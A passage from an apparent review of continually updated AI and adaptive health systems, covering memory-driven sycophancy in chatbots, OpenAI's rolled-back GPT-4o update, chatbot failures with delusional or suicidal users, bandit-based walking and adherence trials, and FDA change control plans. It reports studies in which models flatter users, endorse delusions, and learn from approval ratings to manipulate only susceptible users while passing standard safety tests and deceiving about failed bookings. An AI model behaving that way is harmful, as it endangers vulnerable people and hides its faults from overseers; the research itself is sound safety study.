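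In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how such notes affect later answers. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any earlier conversation. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems.

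| What the model had | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The effect on science and medicine questions was small. But people often ask a health chatbot for judgements, such as whether to confront a relative about drinking, and those may be more like the moral questions than exam questions.

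The extraction step seems to cause much of the problem. On the moral questions, Mem0's notes led to switching in 44% of cases when the chatbot had supported the misconception and 42% when it had challenged it. The rate fell to 7% when the user had accepted the correction. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, switching fell from 41% to 13%, and the model recalled facts from long conversations at least as well as before. They warn that the summaries would probably get worse over months of use because they could not reconcile old information with new.

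When the user had been right, accurate notes led the model to correct 38 to 43% of the science and medicine answers it had first got wrong. Memory therefore makes the model more likely to repeat the user's view, whether or not that view is correct.

### Memory and long conversations in health advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 people. The researchers asked models for advice on personal disputes and checked whether the replies suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile increased agreeableness by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1.

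In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of personal information from the effect of context length. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from fictional users, most of which invited agreement with a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement.

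A long conversation about the user's own troubles can be more harmful than a short one. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) drew its test material from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the standard excerpts of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time when the excerpts also included the previous 350 messages. A chatbot could therefore pass a safety test in a fresh conversation and do considerably worse with someone who has talked to it for weeks.

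Old notes can also mislead a model after a person's condition changes. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of a user with a two-year record of anxiety who now sleeps little without feeling tired, talks very fast and then crashes. These can be signs of bipolar disorder, but the chatbot offers to expand the existing coping strategies for anxiety. The old label has the same effect as an outdated parameter in a frozen model.

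Even an accurate memory doesn't ensure good care. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 people. Each simulation had 60 sessions, and two-thirds of the simulations included a mental health crisis halfway through. After a crisis, 7.4% of the chatbot's advice came too early for the person's stage of recovery, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches. If the user didn't raise the crisis again, 59% to 83% of the relevant sessions, depending on the type of crisis, lacked support that clinicians expected. Most often, the chatbot failed to follow up or plan next steps.

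All the simulations used memory, so they can't show whether it made the care better or worse. They do show that a chatbot can store a record of a crisis without acting on it. A service that wants a chatbot to ask about suicidal thoughts the day after a crisis should schedule that question, as the model may not raise it unprompted.

### Replacing the model for everyone

A new model reaches all users at once, as a scheduled refit does. For example, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

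The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

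A health service that relies on a supplier's model could go through such a change without altering its own code. If its logs record only the service's own version number, investigators won't be able to tell which model gave a piece of advice. Recording the model isn't enough either, because new instructions can change behaviour while the weights stay the same, as Sunday's repair shows.

Keeping the old model has risks too. Moore and colleagues ran several versions of GPT on the same conversations. Delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, rose from 32% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 16% with GPT-5.4. A service that stayed on GPT-4o would have kept the model with the highest rate of the three.

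Some users also become attached to a particular version. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who had been harmed by chatbots and devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory between sessions and check that it was still the same one. An unannounced replacement could distress such people.

### Training on users' approval

OpenAI believes one cause of the failure was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Like steps in the next half hour, ratings are a poor proxy for health. They also carry an extra risk because a language model can adapt its behaviour to the person giving them.

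Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on approval ratings of its replies. In therapy-like conversations, users described urges such as taking drugs, and some rated replies highly for encouraging those urges. When all users rated replies this way, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

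The team then had only 2% of users respond this way. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background information and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the background information no longer described these users as gullible.

Ordinary checks would easily miss a model that manipulates only susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 conversations includes none of them. A model trained with that share of susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training didn't help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but could produce subtler manipulation. In a simulated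 booking service, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking.

These users were simulated, and the team designed their ratings to be exploitable. Real ratings may push less strongly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of cases and the less agreeable answer in 20%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap between those figures grew from 9 to 23 percentage points. A weak average preference is also compatible with Williams and colleagues' result, which depends on only a small minority of users rewarding harmful replies.

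### Combining a bandit with a language model

A language model can also supply information that an updating bandit lacks. The walking app's bandit has inputs for the hour and the number of recent prompts, but not for the ankle the woman sprained yesterday. If its state included every possible obstacle, the bandit would need far more data than one person can supply.

Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, combine a Thompson sampling bandit that has a small state with a language model that has fixed weights. Each day the bandit proposes one of three kinds of message or none. If it proposes a message, the language model reads the person's latest description of their state, such as "I twisted my ankle", and either allows or blocks the message. The bandit then updates from the result.

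The hybrid was tested in simulations of up to 50 days. Three language models decided whether to allow a message, and were correct in 88%, 92% and 99.9% of cases. The hybrid clearly beat the plain bandit when people had a 30% chance each day of becoming unable to walk, but made little difference when the chance was 5%. In one setting where badly timed messages strongly put people off, every simulated person using the plain bandit dropped out before day 50.

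Part of the gain came from sending fewer messages. In this simulation, people tire of messages and recover when the messages stop, but a bandit that maximises only today's reward sends too many. Karine and Marlin suggest this may be why the most accurate language model didn't produce the best overall results. The less accurate models blocked more messages by mistake, which gave people more rest. A comparison with a bandit whose messages were blocked at random, equally often, would show how much reading the descriptions added.

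A real deployment would also have to keep blocked messages from distorting the bandit's data. People walk little when they are ill, so if the bandit treats days when illness blocked a message as ordinary days without one, it will learn that sending nothing reduces walking. As with doses that a doctor overrules, the system should record both the proposed and the final action so that analysts can treat blocked days separately.

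In this design the language model can only withhold a message, so its worst mistake with a walking prompt is a missed suggestion. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a larger role. A bandit chose one of four types of message, such as stressing the benefits of exercise, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text. Over a 30-day study, 54 people rated 941 messages from 1 to 5. Each day, a random draw decided which method produced the message.

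| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random choice of type, fixed text | 2.62 |
| Bandit, fixed text | 2.76 |
| Bandit, text by language model | 3.79 |
| Language model alone | 3.79 |
| Language model with the past 10 days' history | 3.89 |

The language model's text raised ratings by about a point, though its messages were also longer, which may explain some of the increase. Neither the bandit nor the history made a clear difference. The bandit's formula helps explain this, because it adds the same amount for a person's state to the predicted rating of every message type, so the state can't affect which type has the highest predicted rating. The bandit could learn which type people liked best overall, but not which suited someone with low confidence that day.

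The reward was again a form of approval. Only 28 people completed matching surveys before and after the study, and their answers showed no clear change in motivation to exercise.

### Which safeguards carry over

Version pinning prevents silent replacement by keeping a system on an exact version until someone approves a change. For a chatbot, it has to cover the model, its instructions and the memory software. Even then, the same question can get a different answer a week later because the notes in the chatbot's memory have changed. The system should therefore log the notes it inserted for each reply, since the full store won't show which ones it retrieved.

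Developers can test a new version by giving it the same questions and stored notes as the old one. The test set should include fictional users whose notes contain a corrected misconception, an outdated diagnosis or a past crisis. A useful case from *OP-Bench* (2026) has a user refer to something the chatbot never stored, to check whether it replies as if it had. Developers need to ask each question many times because replies vary. If a version gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time, one run has a 95% chance of missing it, while 60 runs together have about a 5% chance.

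A second set of tests should keep the model version fixed while the notes and conversation grow. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports that harmful patterns emerged over extended interactions, not in individual replies. Developers could also test a safeguard described in *AI Psychosis* (2026), in which the model receives a score for signs of delusion in the user's latest message. In experiments, this reduced or reversed the growth of delusion-related language.

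Letting users inspect and delete notes works well for facts they can recognise as wrong, such as meetings that have ended. Deleting a note is also easier than undoing a bad update to shared parameters, provided the conversation hasn't already been used for training. But people are unlikely to delete a note that reflects a false belief they still hold, and someone in a delusional state may value the notes that do the most harm. For medical facts, it should also be possible for a clinician to correct the notes, or for the notes to be corrected against a reliable record.

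Keeping satisfaction ratings out of the reward removes the most direct incentive to please users. Ratings remain useful for finding faults, since a thumbs-down often means something went wrong. But they can still shape the chatbot if a company uses them as a launch criterion, as OpenAI did, and keeps choosing the version that users like best.

An automated judge can also reintroduce pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities they had chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views. A small model trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on rules favouring the opposite quality. A health service that rewards "supportive" replies should therefore check whether its scoring rules still give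 full marks to a chatbot that corrects a patient who is wrong about her tablets.

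## Measuring whether the updates helped

User ratings are weak evidence that an updating system improves health. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, report a trial of daily walking prompts among Fitbit users in the United States. The control group received no prompts, yet at the end of the trial 49% of its members who answered a survey said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family.

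A rise in step counts can also mislead. People whose prompts came from the updating algorithm took over 600 more steps a day in the first month than in the month before the trial, but the control group also took around 400 more. Enrolment began in February and was open only to people who reported low step counts, so better weather and a return to usual activity levels may both have contributed to these increases.

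An evaluation has to establish whether people did better than they would have without the system, whether the updates caused any improvement, and whether the pattern the algorithm found was real or due to chance. The answers can differ. For example, prompts sent at random might get people to walk more without any learning, and an algorithm might correctly learn that a few people respond better in the evening while the average step count hardly changes.

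### What a comparison arm can show

Investigators can answer the first two questions by randomly assigning people to the updating system or to an alternative. The conclusions they can draw depend on which alternative they choose.

| Comparison arm | What a better result in the updating arm suggests |
|---|---|
| No messages | The whole package helps, including the mere fact of getting reminders |
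| Random messages, equally many | Choosing the message or its timing helps |
| A good fixed rule | The algorithm found something the rule's designers had missed |
| A frozen copy of the learned policy | Continuing to update helps |

A trial that compares an updating algorithm with a frozen copy needs to specify when the copy was made, because the date determines which updates the comparison evaluates. If the parameters are frozen at launch, the comparison measures the effect of everything the algorithm learns during the trial. Comparing against a copy from week four measures only the effect of later updates, which is what a health service needs to know if it already has a trained policy and is deciding whether to keep updating it.

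### Adaptive texts against no texts

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on REINFORCE, a six-month trial in 60 people with type 2 diabetes. The trial compared 29 people who got personalised daily text messages with 31 who got none, which is the easiest comparison to beat. An algorithm chose the features of each message, such as whether it stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the consequences of missing it. Everyone in the trial had electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets.

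Average adherence was 74.3% with texts and 67.7% without, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After the team adjusted for patients' baseline characteristics and the method of randomisation, the estimate rose to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Adjustment roughly doubled the estimate, so chance differences between the groups probably matter a lot, as they easily can with about 30 people in each.

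The trial supports sending adaptive texts rather than none, but it can't show that adapting the texts helped. Many earlier trials found that text messages improve adherence, so an ordinary daily reminder might have worked as well.

Lauffenburger and colleagues also report that the model's R², the share of the variation in adherence that it accounts for, rose during the trial. They take this to mean that the algorithm learned to send more effective messages. But a model can predict adherence better simply because it has more data, even if patients take the same number of tablets as before.

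Comparing the messages' results can also mislead, because different messages may have gone to different kinds of patients. Adherence averaged 91% on days when the text reported how often the patient had recently taken the medicine, and 76% to 81% on days when it had other features. The algorithm used past adherence to choose messages, so it may have sent these reports mostly to patients who were already taking their medicine.

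### Learned messages against random ones

The DIAMANTE trial added an arm with random messages. The trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024), followed people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. In the adaptive arm, a Thompson sampling algorithm chose daily feedback on step counts, a motivational message and when to send them. The random arm got messages chosen at random from the same collection. The control group got only a weekly question about mood, which the other two arms also got.

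Daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive arm, 1.6% in the random arm and 3.9% in the control group. The table shows these gains and the starting points. Its last two rows are derived from the paper's estimates.

| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| Estimated daily steps at the start | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
| Estimated gain by day 168 | 606 | 59 | 136 |
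| Estimated daily steps on day 168 | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |
| Average over the whole trial | 3,500 | 3,727 | 3,548 |

The adaptive arm started lowest and ended slightly ahead. According to the straight lines the team fitted, its members walked no more than the others over the 24 weeks as a whole. The raw counts for the first day were further apart than the fitted starting points, at 2,277 steps in the adaptive arm, 3,471 in the random arm and 3,701 in the control group. Since people were assigned at random, the low start was presumably chance, and a group that starts unusually low tends to rise without any help. The differences in the fitted starting points were not statistically significant, so some of the gain may well be real. But expressing the gain as a percentage of a low start makes it look larger.

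The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The model had a random intercept, which gives each person their own average step count, but no random slopes, so it fitted one trend to everyone in an arm. People's trends differ, since one person may take up walking while another hurts a knee. Without random slopes, the model treats 168 days from one person almost as if they were independent evidence about the trend.

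A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The adaptive arm gained 2.80 more steps per day of the trial than the control group, with a standard error of about 0.85. If individual trends vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard error becomes roughly

√[0.85² + s² × (1/55 + 1/57)]

The difference stops being statistically significant once s exceeds about 6 steps per day, which adds up to about 1,000 steps over the trial. The standard deviation of people's average daily counts was 2,237 steps, so personal changes of around 1,000 over six months seem entirely possible.

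The random arm also received fewer messages, because "no message" was one of the options and was chosen far more often there. Participants in that arm got no feedback message on 19.5% of occasions and no motivational message on 24.3%, compared with 6.0% and 9.3% in the adaptive arm. The random arm therefore averaged about 1.56 messages a day and the adaptive arm 1.85, a difference of 48 messages over the trial. The algorithm may have correctly learned that sending a message works better than sending none, but a fixed rule that always sends both messages would provide that benefit without learning anything about individual participants.

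More messages might also have affected how many of the participants' steps were recorded. Their own phones counted the steps, and a text about walking may remind someone to carry the phone or keep the app open. Data were missing for an average of 14 days in the adaptive arm, 20 in the random arm and 26 in the control group.

COVID-19 disrupted recruitment, and the team enrolled 195 people instead of the planned 276. It then excluded 13 who never installed the app or deleted it at once, nine with no step data or fewer than 28 days of it, and five with implausible counts. Excluding people after randomisation can unbalance the arms, although only three of the 27 were excluded for having some step data but less than 28 days of it. Of the 168 who remained, the 105 recruited online showed no significant difference between arms. The result depends heavily on the other 63, who came from public clinics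 in San Francisco. Clinic patients, whom such programmes most often miss, may benefit more, but with about 21 per arm, a few unusual patients could also explain the result.

A yoked arm, in which each person receives the sequence of messages that the algorithm chose for someone else, would have separated the effect of message quantity from the effect of personal fit. Both arms would get the same number and mix of messages, but only one would get messages chosen for the people reading them.

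### Adding a fixed rule

PEARL, the Fitbit trial, was far larger than DIAMANTE and avoided its problem with message quantity, because all three message arms got one prompt a day. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 13,463 people to no prompts, random prompts, a fixed rule or an updating algorithm for 60 days.

Prompts had six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and two delivery times, so there were 12 possible actions. The updating algorithm predicted how each action would change a person's steps over the next 24 hours. It then used epsilon-greedy exploration, taking the action with the best predicted result on 70% or 80% of occasions and otherwise picking one of the 12 at random. The fixed rule relied on a questionnaire at the start. Someone who reported trouble with planning, for example, was more likely to get planning prompts throughout the trial.

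The table gives the extra gain in daily steps in the updating arm compared with each of the others.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 (P = 0.0002) | 210 (P = 0.012) |
| Random prompts | 218 (P = 0.005) | 147 (P = 0.08) |
| Fixed rule | 238 (P = 0.002) | 135 (P = 0.10) |

The team had chosen the second month for its main analysis, although the first month's results look convincing. It had also named four main comparisons: random prompts with no prompts, the fixed rule with random prompts, the updating algorithm with random prompts, and the updating algorithm with the fixed rule. After correction for making four comparisons, none was statistically significant, and both P values for the updating algorithm became 0.195. The updating algorithm's advantage over no prompts was not one of the four, so its P value of 0.012 is weaker evidence than it seems.

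The 95% confidence interval for the second-month advantage over the fixed rule runs from about −25 to 295 steps, so a useful effect remains possible. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted a version of the paper with the same main title in August 2026. In its abstract, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) write that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules". They give the second-month gain over no prompts there but omit the smaller gains over random prompts and the fixed rule.

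The fixed rule was also a weak baseline. It did no better than random prompts, trailing them by 20 steps in the first month and leading by 12 in the second. It sent many prompts about using one's surroundings, the theme users rated worst. Comments from users suggest that these prompts often required pavements or stairs that people didn't have. The algorithm therefore outperformed a rule based on one questionnaire. Developers of a frozen system would normally fit its rule to earlier trial data, and such a rule might have been much harder to beat.

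A fixed rule could have captured part of what the algorithm learned. Compared with random selection, the algorithm sent 10% more prompts about people's ability to exercise and 7% more at the later delivery time. If most of its advantage came from these differences, a fixed rule favouring those prompts for everyone would do nearly as well. A frozen copy of the algorithm could even do better for a while, because it wouldn't need to explore. If the whole advantage over random prompts arose on the 70% to 80% of occasions when the algorithm followed its own prediction, a copy that always followed the prediction would have an advantage 25% to 43% larger until people's responses changed.

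The analysis covered only 7,711 people, or 57% of those assigned (the paper prints 68%). Some people were excluded because they had walked too much before the trial, which the prompts couldn't have affected. Others had too few days of step data in one of the months, and prompts could affect whether someone keeps wearing a Fitbit. The analysis kept 55% of the control group and 59% of the updating arm. This gap is small, but it could still bias estimates of effects as small as 100 or 200 steps.

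### The missing frozen copy

None of these trials compared an updating policy with a frozen copy of the same policy. The insulin-injection trial came closer by comparing the same dosing app with and without weekly updates, but patients and doctors could still change the doses in its comparison group.

Trials of prompts may avoid this comparison partly because it requires so many participants, since a strong comparison arm leaves only a small difference to detect. With about 2,000 people per arm, PEARL's standard error for a difference between two arms was about 82 steps. Investigators would need about 4,600 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 150 steps, and about 42,000 per arm if updating adds only 50 steps to what a frozen copy achieves.

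A cheaper design switches each person at random between the frozen and updating versions, perhaps every two weeks. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between people. But habits formed under one version last into the next period, so the design works best for effects that fade quickly.

Researchers have not yet compared Oralytics with and without updates. The registry entry for its first trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a single group. Everyone in it used the updating algorithm, so the trial can't show what the updates added. Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis to later work.

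A second trial, with 230 people, began in 2026 and should finish in September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and the app, but only one arm gets coaching, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry record. As in REINFORCE, a good result would support the coaching package as a whole but would not show how much any learning contributed.

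A factorial trial randomises each component separately, so it can isolate the effect of one without an arm for every alternative. WalkIT Arizona followed 500 adults for a year and randomised both their step goals (adaptive or static) and the timing of their financial rewards (immediate or delayed). The group with adaptive goals and immediate rewards did best, according to ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022). But a fixed formula can calculate adaptive goals from recent performance, so the result provides little evidence about re-estimating parameters. A trial with the same design could test updating itself by randomly assigning half of each group to frozen parameters.

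### Real learning or luck

Researchers can check whether an algorithm's estimates reflect a real pattern even without a comparison arm, but they need more than a graph of the estimates. Suppose prompts have no effect, but someone happens to brush their teeth for longer after the first few. The algorithm raises its estimate of the prompts' effect and sends more of them, so it collects fewer of the unprompted sessions that would reveal the mistake. Each new estimate also reuses the old data, so the estimates may stay above zero for weeks and look like steady learning on the graph.

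*Did we personalize?* introduced a resampling test for this problem. It has four steps:

1. Fit a simulator to each person's data.
2. Set the effect of a prompt to zero in the simulator and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Rerun the learning algorithm in this simulated world many times, with new random choices of when to send prompts.
4. Compare the learning curves from the reruns with the real one.

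If the reruns often produce a pattern as strong as the real one, luck is enough to explain it.

The first application was to HeartSteps, whose algorithm learned a separate model for each user. The researchers called a user's curve interesting if the estimated benefit of a suggestion was above zero at least 90% of the time, or at most 10% of the time. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this definition. The researchers then reran the trial 500 times with no true effect, and about a fifth of the reruns produced a more extreme count, so the 18 users are weak evidence of learning.

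The direction of the estimates was more informative. For 17 of the 18 users, suggestions consistently appeared to help, and no rerun had that many. Consistently negative estimates occurred for only one real user but were common in the reruns. Their frequency in the reruns makes sense because the algorithm deducts an allowance for the burden of repeated suggestions before calculating whether one is worthwhile, so a suggestion with no effect can look harmful. The researchers split the count by direction to refine their first result, so this finding should be checked in another trial. In a separate test of each of the 18 users, 13 had curves that would rarely arise by chance.

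The same method can test whether the algorithm was right to treat users differently depending on their current state. The estimated benefit consistently depended on how variable recent step counts had been at that time of day for 39 of 60 users, and on location for 7 of 12. Both counts were higher than in any rerun in which that feature made no difference. The design team had also expected engagement with the app to matter, but the benefit consistently depended on it for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than occurred by chance in the reruns. The team could redefine that feature, or drop it from the next version so that there are fewer weights to estimate.

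Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 states in Oralytics. They tracked the estimated effect of a prompt, divided by its standard deviation, across the weekly updates. For each state, they simulated 500 trials in which prompts had no effect in that state. The table describes the three states they highlight.

| State | Apparent lesson | Comparison with the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, about 28 seconds of recent brushing, prompts at 20% of recent sessions, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | The real curve moved away from the reruns |
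| Morning, about 100 seconds, prompts at 45%, app opened | Prompts don't help | The real curve moved away from the reruns |
| Morning, about 28 seconds, prompts at 45%, app not opened | Prompts help | The reruns looked much the same |

In the last state, the real estimates had climbed during the trial, and without the test the team might have reported the rise as a discovery. The evidence for the other two is encouraging but informal, because it depends on reading graphs, and when researchers examine 16 states, one may stand out by luck. The estimates also concern the reward, which includes a penalty for frequent prompts, so "don't help" may not mean that prompts shortened anyone's brushing.

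The test's reliability depends on how realistic its simulator is. The HeartSteps simulator used the same kind of equation as the algorithm, although the researchers added back each person's real prediction errors to preserve some of what the equation missed. Passing the test also doesn't show that the learning made people healthier, because an algorithm can learn a real difference that is too small to affect health, such as two seconds of toothbrushing.

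### When ordinary confidence intervals fail

Researchers also want to use data from an updating system to estimate how well each treatment works. The usual formulas can give wrong results because earlier outcomes influenced who got which treatment later.

Suppose a person has a 50% chance of brushing in any session. An app sends one prompt. If she brushes, it sends another, and if she doesn't, it stops. An analyst then calculates the share of prompts that she followed by brushing. Half the time, she fails to brush after the first prompt and the share is 0. A quarter of the time she brushes once out of twice, and a quarter of the time she brushes twice. The average share is

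(0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.375

This is well below the true 50% because data collection stops after a bad start, leaving the low share uncorrected. After a good start, another prompt follows and often lowers the share.

Thompson sampling causes a milder version of this bias. It can also make the confidence interval unreliable, because the usual formula assumes that estimates from repeated trials would follow a bell curve. If luck determines whether the algorithm sends many prompts or few, the estimates follow a lopsided or otherwise irregular distribution, and a 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. A larger trial doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the proportion of prompts may still vary between repeats.

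The bias mainly threatens comparisons within the updating arm, such as which of REINFORCE's messages worked best. Comparisons between whole arms are safer because investigators assign people to arms before any outcomes occur.

Limiting the probabilities reduces the bias. If the app in the example sends the second prompt with a probability of 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, the average share rises from 37.5% to 42.5%. Importance weighting with the stored probabilities removes the remaining bias. The analyst counts each success after a prompt as 1 divided by the probability of that prompt, then divides the total by the number of sessions, including those without a prompt. The first prompt was certain, so a success there counts as 1. A success after the second prompt counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the first session went well and 1/0.2 = 5 if it didn't. The average estimate is then exactly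 50%.

The disadvantage is that the estimates are noisy. For someone who brushes only after the second prompt, the estimate is (0 + 5)/2, or 250%. This is absurd for a single person, and such errors average out only over many people. The method fails if an action had no chance of occurring. Doubly robust estimation can reduce the noise.

Another correction uses the update schedule. If an app updates every Sunday, its parameters stay fixed during the week. The analyst can estimate the effect of a prompt separately for each week, divide each estimate by its standard error and give the results equal weight. Chance results in one week then no longer affect how much later weeks count. But the method wastes information when some weeks have much more data than others, and it needs enough sessions with and without a prompt in every week.

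Some confidence intervals stay valid however the algorithm used past outcomes and whenever the analyst looks at the results. They are wider than ordinary intervals because they rely on fewer assumptions. They suit monitoring during a trial, when staff may check the results every week and stop as soon as something seems wrong.

### Getting the same answer twice

Pooling also makes uncertainty harder to estimate. All 1,993 people analysed in PEARL's updating arm got prompts from a policy that learned from the whole arm. If a few early participants had responded differently, everyone's later prompts might have changed. The usual standard error assumes these people are independent, so it describes uncertainty about the policy learned in this trial but doesn't cover the possibility that a second trial, with different early responses, would produce another policy. Enrolling more people who share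 one model still gives only one run of the algorithm.

The smooth curve that Oralytics uses to set prompt probabilities reduces this problem. Suppose prompts have almost no effect, but one trial estimates that they increase brushing by 1 second and a repeat estimates that they reduce it by 1 second, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. With ordinary Thompson sampling and the usual limits on the probability, the app would send prompts 80% of the time after the first trial and 20% after the second. With the Oralytics curve, and the constant that matches its graph, it would send them about 35% and 26% of the time.

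A smooth curve also makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. When a small error in a shared parameter causes only a small change in everyone's prompts, analysts can work out how the error spreads through the group and widen the standard errors to match. With a sharp cut-off, the same small error can reverse the treatment of every participant, so this calculation no longer works.

Smoothing gives up some immediate benefit. If prompts really add 1 second of brushing, sending them 35% of the time instead of 80% reduces brushing by an average of 0.45 seconds per session. If they add 12 seconds, both methods send them about 80% of the time, so brushing time is almost the same.

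## Getting approval for a system that changes

Suppose a maker gets approval in January for an app that recommends insulin doses and refits its shared model every week. By the following January the model has had 52 updates, and the app is recommending doses using parameters that no regulator has examined. According to Lee and colleagues, traditional device rules assume that a maker can establish safety at one point in time and that performance then stays the same.

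A regulator could require a new application for every update, but makers might then stop updating. Gerke and colleagues argue that makers would want to avoid the cost of review, and that proposing an update suggests a flaw in the version already on sale. Insulin pumps don't have this problem because the FDA clears the update rule along with the pump. The dosing app is a harder case because each refit changes the advice for all its users at once.

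### The US change control plan

In the United States, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application for a device. The plan lists the changes the maker may later make without applying again and explains how the maker will test each one. The first plans date to 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the plans are optional, so a maker can still apply separately for each change.

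The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), has the same three main elements as the 2024 version it replaced. The table applies these elements to the dosing app.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the dosing app |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic | Refit the weights every week on new records from the same kinds of patient, with no new inputs |
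| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand | Keep 2,000 patients' records out of all training, and release a version only if its errors on them stay below a set limit |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the tests reduce the risks | A refit could suit most adults but overdose children, so test children separately |

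In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and expects the device to keep its intended use. If a new version fails its test because of the planned change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. A maker that departs from its plan generally breaks US device law, and the FDA can seek to seize the product or stop its sale.

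The 2024 text also covers changes that software makes automatically. The FDA will consider them, but notes that they add complexity and suggests limiting how far an automatic update can go. A plan must state whether a change will be the same for everyone or differ between hospitals or individual patients. If it will differ, the plan must explain which local conditions justify the difference.

Changes to a single patient's model are difficult to test. A manufacturer can check a shared model against records set aside from 2,000 patients, but it can't do this for a model that belongs to one person and changes every night. Instead, the manufacturer has to test the update rule on many past or simulated patients and limit how far the rule can change any one patient's dose.

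### How small losses add up

Suppose a model classifies 90% of patients correctly, and its plan lets each new version be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last. Some allowance is necessary because no test can prove that two versions are equally accurate. But ten new versions that each lose 2 points would reduce accuracy to 70% without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one.

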